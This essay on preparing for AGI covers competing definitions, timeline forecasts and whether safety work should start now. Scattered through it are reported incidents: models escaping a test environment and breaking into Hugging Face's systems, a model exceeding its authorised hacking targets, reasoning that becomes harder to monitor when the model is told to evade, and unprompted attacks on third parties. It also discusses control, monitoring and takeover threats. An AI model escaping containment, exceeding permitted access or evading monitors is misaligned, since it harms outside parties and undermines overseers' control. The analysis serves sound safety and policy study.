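# Preparing for several kinds of AGI before they arrive

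## What AGI means and how there could be more than one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can. For most of the history of AI, researchers built narrower systems, such as a program that played chess or one that read handwriting, and AGI was a distant goal. A single large language model, trained on a very large amount of text, can hold a conversation, write software and operate a computer. By 2026 these models did such tasks well enough that some researchers and executives thought AGI had already arrived.

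People who expect AGI to be both useful and dangerous disagree about how to prepare for it. Some think safety work should start now, whether AGI is two years away or thirty, because parts of that work may be slow. Others would wait until there is more to study, and some would prefer that nobody build AGI at all. They also disagree about how many systems to expect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that researchers designed most current safety methods with a single powerful system in mind. There may instead be several, controlled by rival companies or states, and they may not all work the same way.

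### Basic terms

An AGI could do a company's accounts in the morning and learn an unfamiliar laboratory technique in the afternoon, without its developers building anything new for the second job. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. A superintelligence would need a much larger advantage than that, and would need it in law, engineering and persuasion as well as mathematics. Some writers use the word differently. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) uses it for an AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own purposes, so the loss of human control is part of the definition.

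*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, users or society intend. A *misaligned* system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it covers only one kind of misconduct, and OpenAI both trained the model and designed the test.

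*Control* is the set of limits and oversight meant to keep an AI system safe even if it is misaligned. While customers use Astra, OpenAI automatically checks its reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised. Alignment and control can change in opposite directions in the same model. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring.

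*Governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. For example, the US government looked at Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework that expressly rules out any power to clear models in advance, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

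### What the leading systems could do by autumn 2026

Astra works directly inside ordinary software, where it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In another security test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the same month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. If the proof survives peer review, it will settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to The Hornet, a commentary for business leaders. The Hornet also noted that two mathematicians had questioned how OpenAI reached the result.

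The results remain uneven. Astra scored only 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, though this was the best score in OpenAI's comparison.

OpenAI's main rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini. Both companies and Meta announced updates in the week of Astra's launch, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Which model leads depends on the test. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 at mathematics but trailed it on an index that combines many tests.

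### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours, in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but conceded that it was more or less here, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

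In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, had made a more careful case that AGI has arrived, in a comment in the journal *Nature*. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university, they argue that general intelligence requires both breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. They apply three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, much as one might judge a human being: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans manage. They conclude that current language models pass the first two tiers, and that we don't require more than this of people.

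They also answer the usual objections. Language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, but people have false memories. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also compare AI with an individual person, but they reach the opposite verdict. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, weight them equally, and adapt the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the totals are out of date, but the scoring rule explains the disagreement. Only 100% counts as AGI, so a system that lacks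 one ability fails however well it does on the rest. Chen and colleagues would ask whether the missing ability is essential to intelligence or just something humans happen to have.

This matters most for memory. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was not here yet. The gaps he named included continual learning, because most models stop learning when their training ends, as NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports. Astra can now keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. The two camps will disagree about whether that counts as learning or as record-keeping.

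ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's test puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, and about 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It looks much less efficient by cost, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

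Google DeepMind's researchers divide AGI into levels. According to Benjamin Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, these run from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" AGI to superintelligence, and a 2025 update placed current systems at the lowest level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard altogether. It argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful sense, and recommends building specialised systems and measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

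Better tests alone are therefore unlikely to end the dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities, rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. Aguilera Briones took the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on economic value gave no clear answer, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the other three families rejected the claim. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight now. The paper's broader prediction has held up better. In September 2026 a model nearly completed a test of learning efficiency,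 and the test's creators did not change their answer about whether AI had reached AGI.

Money has also depended on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the two firms needed a more precise definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. By one account, the firms defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they appear to have dropped the clause.

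The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers approaching the mountain discuss what it will be like inside the cloud and bring ropes because they won't be able to see far. When they get there, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered it, although some time later they are clearly above it. The concept of AGI was similarly useful for planning from a distance, but it becomes much less useful at the edge of the cloud, which is roughly where Ord thinks AI is now. Ord would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* paper does, but accepts that this is debatable.

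### What "before AGI arrives" can still mean

If AGI may already be here, preparations need a deadline other than its arrival. Ord proposes the point at which AI causes changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Ord chooses this point because plans that produce results after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, and gives 2038 as a median forecast for it. People can ask what should be in place by then whether or not they think Astra is AGI.

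This threshold is vague too. Its examples could come years apart, and people might argue for a long time about whether AI "could take over". Ord concedes this but prefers vagueness to false precision. A precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely, draws attention to the last few jobs, which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with danger. One would still have to work out how the milestone relates to the deadline for solving alignment.

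I think Ord's choice is right for planning, with one qualification.

Defences against specific AI dangers are needed by different dates, some of which have already passed. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Defences against that were needed by September 2026, whether or not Astra counts as AGI. A model that could endanger humanity seemed further off at the time, though not to everyone. The Hornet judged that no existing model had enough reach in the real world to do so, but the same piece reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue swarms of AI agents might seize control of the internet in a year or less.

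### Four senses of "several AGIs"

In the simplest case, having more than one AGI means having many copies of one model. A developer can train a model once and run it many times, so if Astra is an AGI, there is one for every customer using it at a given moment. The safety concern is *correlated failure*, in which several systems go wrong in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. The 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to every copy of that model, so having one copy check another would not have provided an independent opinion. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies because agents that share a base model may be less misaligned with one another, but this is reassuring only if the agents are also aligned with people.

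Rival systems of similar design are a different case. Astra, Claude and Gemini are all large language models with further training, but they belong to competing companies that make their own decisions about testing and release. Safety depends on whether one developer pulls far ahead and on how the race affects the care each developer takes. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. A company loses more from such a delay when its competitors are about to launch, as three were that week.

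Systems could also differ in how they work. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. The Millennium Project collected several proposals for other designs. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, would combine a language model with a logical reasoning system and a system that learns by a process like evolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, would abandon generative models and build systems that learn a model of the world by observing it. Safety work on one design may not carry over to another. For instance, checks that read a model's written reasoning would not work on a system that does not reason in words.

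Finally, a network of narrower agents might have a general ability that none of them has alone, which Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and has a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. None of them could have produced the report alone. A developer who tested each agent separately might find nothing remarkable, so the safety question is who would notice that the network had become generally capable, and who would be accountable for it.

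These situations can overlap. The agents in a network might be copies of one model or come from several rival companies, and a safeguard that works in one arrangement may do little in another. Anyone preparing for AGI therefore has to decide when to prepare, and how many and what kinds of systems to prepare for.

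## The case for preparing now, whatever the arrival date

A median forecast of 2038 appears to leave twelve years for preparation. People who want to start now think this is the wrong way to read a forecast, and their argument doesn't need AGI to be close. It runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world. It could be a few years away or several decades.
2. The uncertainty will not clear up until it is too late to do very much.
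3. Some preparations take years, however much money and talent people put into them.
4. Some chances to act will disappear well before the event itself.
5. Preparing too late would cost far more than preparing too early.

If all five premises hold, at least the slow preparations should begin at once, but not necessarily the rest. Some of the premises are also less certain than others.

### How uncertain the date is

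Toby Ord defends a wide range of dates in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. The forecast is for transformative AI, Ord's term for AI that causes changes on the scale of a civilisation. The median is 2038, but Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, about a 20% chance within 5 years, and a 10% chance of a wait longer than a century.

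One reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These are different milestones, which explains some of the gap. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow forecast must still believe that those who disagree are almost certainly wrong, and that among equally competent people this belief will often be mistaken.

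The forecasters are also unsure individually. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research within a couple of years, and has a reputation for expecting AGI very soon. Ord reports Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The probability is 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

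Both have since given new forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again, and a commenter put Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI less than two and a half years away. The August dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they are not directly comparable with Ord's. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord kept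 the median at 2038 but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

None of this shows that a range as wide as Ord's is right. Disagreement is a good reason to widen a forecast only if the people who disagree have comparably good evidence, and someone who has studied the question closely might reasonably be more confident. But the argument for preparing now would hold with a much narrower range, as long as it included a real chance of arrival within a few years and a real chance of arrival after a decade or more, as Kokotajlo's distribution in March did.

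### Whether waiting would settle the date

Ord thinks we will probably remain uncertain about when AGI will arrive until it is almost here, when only crude responses will still be possible. Waiting for a clear forecast might be sensible if one were going to come in 2028.

The recent history of forecasting gives some support to preparing now, whatever the arrival date. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, but the aggregate 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries. Opinion can also reverse. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why experts expected a longer wait than they had a year earlier. By the time Wiblin published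 it, they were already changing their minds again.

More data does not necessarily help, because people disagree about how useful AI is today. The simplest of the AI Futures Project's forecasting models shows how much this matters. Let *u* be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers at AI companies, and suppose that *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, then it will arrive in

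*D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2 and *D* = 5, which give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. Measurements of *u* vary widely, though. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If *D* stays at 5, the automated coder is nearly four years away with a speed-up of 1.04 and just over one year away with a speed-up of 4. Two people who accept the same model could therefore differ by two and a half years because they disagree about the current speed-up.

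However, the group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, and the group concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work together and see the same evidence, have not come closer to agreeing on when expert-level AI will arrive.

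If each advance in AI is modest, there may also never be a moment when decision-makers all agree that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress becomes very fast.) An agreed trigger would help with responses that take months.

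Ord's claim may be too strong, since forecasts could well become more precise in the last year or two before AGI arrives. That would be enough warning for a task that takes a year. But waiting to start a seven-year task would be safe only if forecasters could predict AGI's arrival seven years ahead, and nothing in their record suggests that they can.

### How long preparation takes

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check whether civilian nuclear material is going into weapons, are the usual example of slow preparation. In June 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and in 1961 its board adopted the first general rules for safeguards, which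 covered only the smaller reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, took effect in 1970. Even then, Iraq hid a weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency did not adopt a standard agreement giving its inspectors wider access until 1997.

The time from the first proposal to a working system was 15 years if limited rules count as a working system, 24 years if the treaty is required, and 51 years if inspectors must also have the means to look for hidden sites.

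Some of that time reflected the superpowers' hostility to each other more than the work involved, and starting sooner would not have changed that. They could also move quickly when frightened. The Cuban missile crisis was in October 1962, and by the following June they had agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963 they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final negotiations took less than two weeks, though they drew on several years of earlier talks. Starting early on an AI treaty might therefore not bring it any closer, but governments could then have a worked-out text ready when they suddenly want one.

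MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office when it starts. Officials will also have to rely partly on what they learned beforehand. Procedure also takes time, even in an emergency. The US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

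Ord adds examples from research and advocacy. A book takes about five years to have much effect, because it has to be planned, written, published and read. Around 2016, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Ten years later the field has hundreds of practitioners. No one could have built it in a year, however urgent it seemed, because most of those practitioners had yet to be trained.

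### What a five-year delay costs

Ord's figures give a rough estimate of how much delay raises the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow task is finished. Ord's curve puts the probability of arrival at 20% within five years and 50% within twelve. If the probability rises evenly in between, it reaches 20 + 30 × 2/7, or about 29%, at seven years, which is about the time from Eisenhower's speech to the first safeguards rules. A seven-year task that begins now therefore has about a 29% chance of being unfinished when transformative AI arrives. If the task begins in five years, it finishes in year twelve, and the chance is 50%.

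If unfinished work is worthless, starting now keeps an expected 71% of the task's value, compared with 50% for waiting. Waiting is therefore better only if it makes the finished work more than about 1.43 times as valuable.

This assumes that the task takes seven years whenever it begins, and that the finished work is worth the same however soon AI arrives afterwards. It also assumes that work still unfinished when AI arrives is worthless, which is probably too pessimistic, since a partly built inspection agency may be better than none. The table shows the results if unfinished work keeps half its value, and the results if Kokotajlo's March distribution replaces Ord's.

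| Case | Value kept if work starts now | Value kept if work starts in five years | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's dates, unfinished work worthless | 71% | 50% | 1.43 times |
| Ord's dates, unfinished work keeps half its value | 86% | 75% | 1.14 times |
| Kokotajlo's dates, unfinished work worthless | about 37% | at most 24% | at least 1.5 times |

The result is quite sensitive to how much an unfinished project is worth, and less sensitive to the forecast. On Kokotajlo's dates, a seven-year task will probably finish too late even if it starts today, which is a reason to prefer quicker tasks. But for someone committed to the seven-year task, the penalty for delay is about as large as on Ord's dates, or slightly larger.

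Two further variations favour waiting more. The first is a short delay. On Ord's figures, delaying the seven-year task by one year lowers the chance of finishing it in time from 71% to 67%, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the work 6% more valuable. A year of progress in AI could easily do that for some kinds of technical research. But the same reasoning will seem just as good next year, and after five such delays the work would have to be 1.43 times as valuable, as already calculated.

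Waiting might also shorten the task. If AI tools available in five years could cut a seven-year project to two years, it would finish in year seven whether it started now or then. Gains from later tools and knowledge are central to the economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting. The size of those gains depends on the kind of work. Programming and data analysis already go faster with AI, but negotiating a treaty or earning the trust of inspectors may not speed up nearly as much.

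### Which problems can be left to superintelligence

The extreme version of waiting is to work only on alignment beforehand and leave every other problem to a superintelligence. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them for us.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until later. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs manually will make a difference only until it does. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology for shaping what people want, to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait, though they would like a few people to build up expertise. They think many other problems need work now.

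"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could take less than ten years, because the total amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

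They call the most important developments of such a period *grand challenges*. Formally, a development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, extreme concentration of power, the permanent lock-in of one group's values, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, new competitive pressures, and damage to society's ability to reason. It also includes making good use of any new abundance, and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

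MacAskill and Moorhouse's test has two parts, one of which is whether a problem will arrive before an AI able to manage it. AI takeover, destructive weapons, damage to public reasoning and the concentration of power may all do so. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence would not help restore the balance, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since an AI working with willing and already powerful humans has an easier job than one working alone. Cybersecurity seems to fit the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities required defences in September 2026, when no superintelligence was available to provide them.

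The other part is whether the opportunity to deal with a problem will close before superintelligence arrives, even if the problem itself comes later. Precedent is one way this can happen. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new ones by around 2027. A rule about mining asteroids could later govern far larger claims. Early rules on autonomous weapons might similarly affect how many drones countries build later.

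An opportunity can also close when people find out who has won. Neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, and each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. They could therefore promise in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one side has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to make such a promise, and it may not have much reason to honour one it made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making these promises credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help.

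Some preparation is worthwhile because it lets people benefit from AI's help sooner. Officials in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States, for example, have had difficulty using the best publicly available models. Changing procurement rules and training staff would be dull work, but in a period of very fast change, getting good advice from AI a few months earlier might matter a great deal.

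The test makes a convincing case against leaving everything to superintelligence, but it is less useful for setting priorities. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge which problems can wait without estimating how long the gap between each danger and its remedy would be. If AI became good at defending networks or checking treaties earlier than they expect, more of the problems could wait.

### What it costs to be early

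A simple calculation supports the claim that being late is worse than being early. Suppose a preparation costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if transformative AI arrived within five years. Ord puts the chance of that arrival at 1 in 5, so the preparation is worth making if *L* is more than five times *C*. That condition is easy to meet when the loss is a catastrophe. Ord compares a government that ignores the early dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

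Many preparations also waste little if nobody ends up needing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if tests reveal a specific dangerous ability. Until then, the developer only has to design and run the tests. They compare this to home insurance, which is too late to buy once a fire has started.

Other preparations have greater drawbacks. Ord worries that if people who warn about AI become associated with a particular year and it passes uneventfully, politicians may stop listening to them. He expects some of this when 2027 comes. Safety research can also go out of date, since researchers nine years before Ord's essay had no large language models to study. A company that believes AGI is imminent may also see that as a reason to build it first.

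Binding rules are the hardest preparations to justify making early. If early precedents last for decades, early mistakes will too, and a badly drafted treaty on AI could be as difficult to replace as a good one. The case for acting early is therefore strong for measures that need few resources or are easy to undo, but a permanent rule needs a separate argument that its drafters already know enough to write it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend general improvements in decision-making and narrower measures useful across many possible futures, an approach that avoids most of this problem.

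### Which arrival dates deserve the most work

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to work on. A plan for 2028 can assume roughly the present companies, governments and methods, but a plan for 2035 has to allow for change. Ord suggests that by then the leading companies may have failed in a crash, China may have caught up in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. They are probably undervaluing projects that need five years or more.

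Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in reply that forecasts should be broad, but argued that most of the available workforce, weighted by ability, should concentrate on short timelines. One of Greenblatt's reasons is that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each contributes more. Work on short timelines is also easier to target, because less will change before it matters. Early scenarios are riskier, so there is more risk to reduce, and people may think better about the near future. Greenblatt adds that work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true.

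These positions are closer than they look. Ord describes a portfolio for a whole community, which could still include the slow projects Ord wants even if most people worked on early scenarios. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the probabilities. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps 80% of its expected value and has to be 1.25 times as good as one that pays off immediately. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years. If that milestone, which may come somewhat before Ord's, is the deadline, the same project has to be twice as good. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, and guesses that an option needing five to ten years would remain the best about half the time. With Greenblatt's probabilities, that would happen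 less often.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, sets the probabilities aside and asks how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calls this *leverage*, and separates two kinds of work:

- For work that prevents AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if takeover doesn't happen.
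- For work that improves the future in other ways, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Greenblatt's argument is mostly about the reduction in takeover risk. According to the note, people forget to multiply that reduction by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then takes control of everything.

To estimate the value of a future without AI takeover, the two authors each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. The table lists the first author's figure before the second's.

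| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| all four (the product) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

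The authors disagree enormously about the absolute values, mainly because the second has a much stricter idea of good enough values. They agree that 2035 is best. For both, the early scenario suffers from hasty decisions and a greater risk of a coup, and the late one from the growing chance that an authoritarian China gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. (The note prints 0.14 for the first author's 2045 total, but the four figures multiply to about 0.16. This narrows the first author's gap between 2035 and 2045 without changing the order.)

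A future without takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on the first author's numbers, and 54% more on the second's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 one only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, because they can start immediately and there would be no time to train others. Donors, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, whereas by 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and perhaps AI researchers to hire. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of this money and talent, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six.

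For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, the note tentatively favours arrival dates around 2045, on the grounds that a slower transition makes humanity more likely to avoid takeover, giving the improvements a chance to matter.

The figures are very rough. The note describes many of them as illegible guesses and says that the 2027 scenario might have ranked first on another day. The leverage at each date also has to be weighted by that date's probability. With Greenblatt's probabilities, a 30 or 50% leverage advantage for 2035 would often not outweigh the greater likelihood of early arrival, especially for a researcher who can start today. It could be enough for a donor who shares Ord's forecast, or for someone deciding whether to spend ten years building an institution.

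## The case for waiting, for adapting, and for not building AGI

People who debate when AGI will arrive take for granted that early work on it is worthwhile and that somebody will build it. The economist Robin Hanson questions the value of early work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AGI is the wrong thing to plan around. Others accept that AGI is close and conclude that governments should delay or forbid it.

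### Waiting until problems appear

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that people should usually wait to spend resources on a problem until it appears "in a substantial form", because resources saved now will be larger later. He said that anyone who wants to spend earlier on AI has to show that it is an exception, perhaps because early effort has unusual leverage. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the same interview, adds that people will know more about the problem later. Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that people had to coordinate on anything big ahead of time.

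Money saved during a five-year delay grows by 28% if it earns 5% a year. On Ord's dates, delaying a seven-year task by five years is worthwhile only if the finished work becomes at least 1.43 times as valuable. If results rise in line with spending, better knowledge would have to add only another 12%. That is a modest requirement for laboratory research, but saving helps less with a treaty, which is rarely delayed by lack of money.

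*Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022) concludes that people have expressed fears like those about AI over admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition (the forum post *Robin Hanson asks “Why Not Wait On AI Risk?”* reproduces the conclusion). Hanson thinks these fears are more about change in general than about AI. People already stage coups against one another, so Hanson sees no special reason to worry about AI coups unless progress is lumpy, with one system suddenly far ahead of the rest. A commenter on *Linkpost* (2022) objected that Hanson was offering a separate argument for safety without answering the arguments for danger.

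A better reply uses Hanson's own rule that people should start work once a problem has appeared in substantial form. By that rule, work on some AI risks should start now, because the concrete signs that Hanson correctly expected have appeared. The break-in at Hugging Face is one of several cases. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that systems from several laboratories have attacked third parties without being told to. Britain's AI Security Institute launched an attack by accident while testing a model.

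The doubt about advance coordination has held up less well. After these incidents, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, says that even if the two leaders agreed to stop, the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China had stopped. Someone would need to develop that technology before the warning came.

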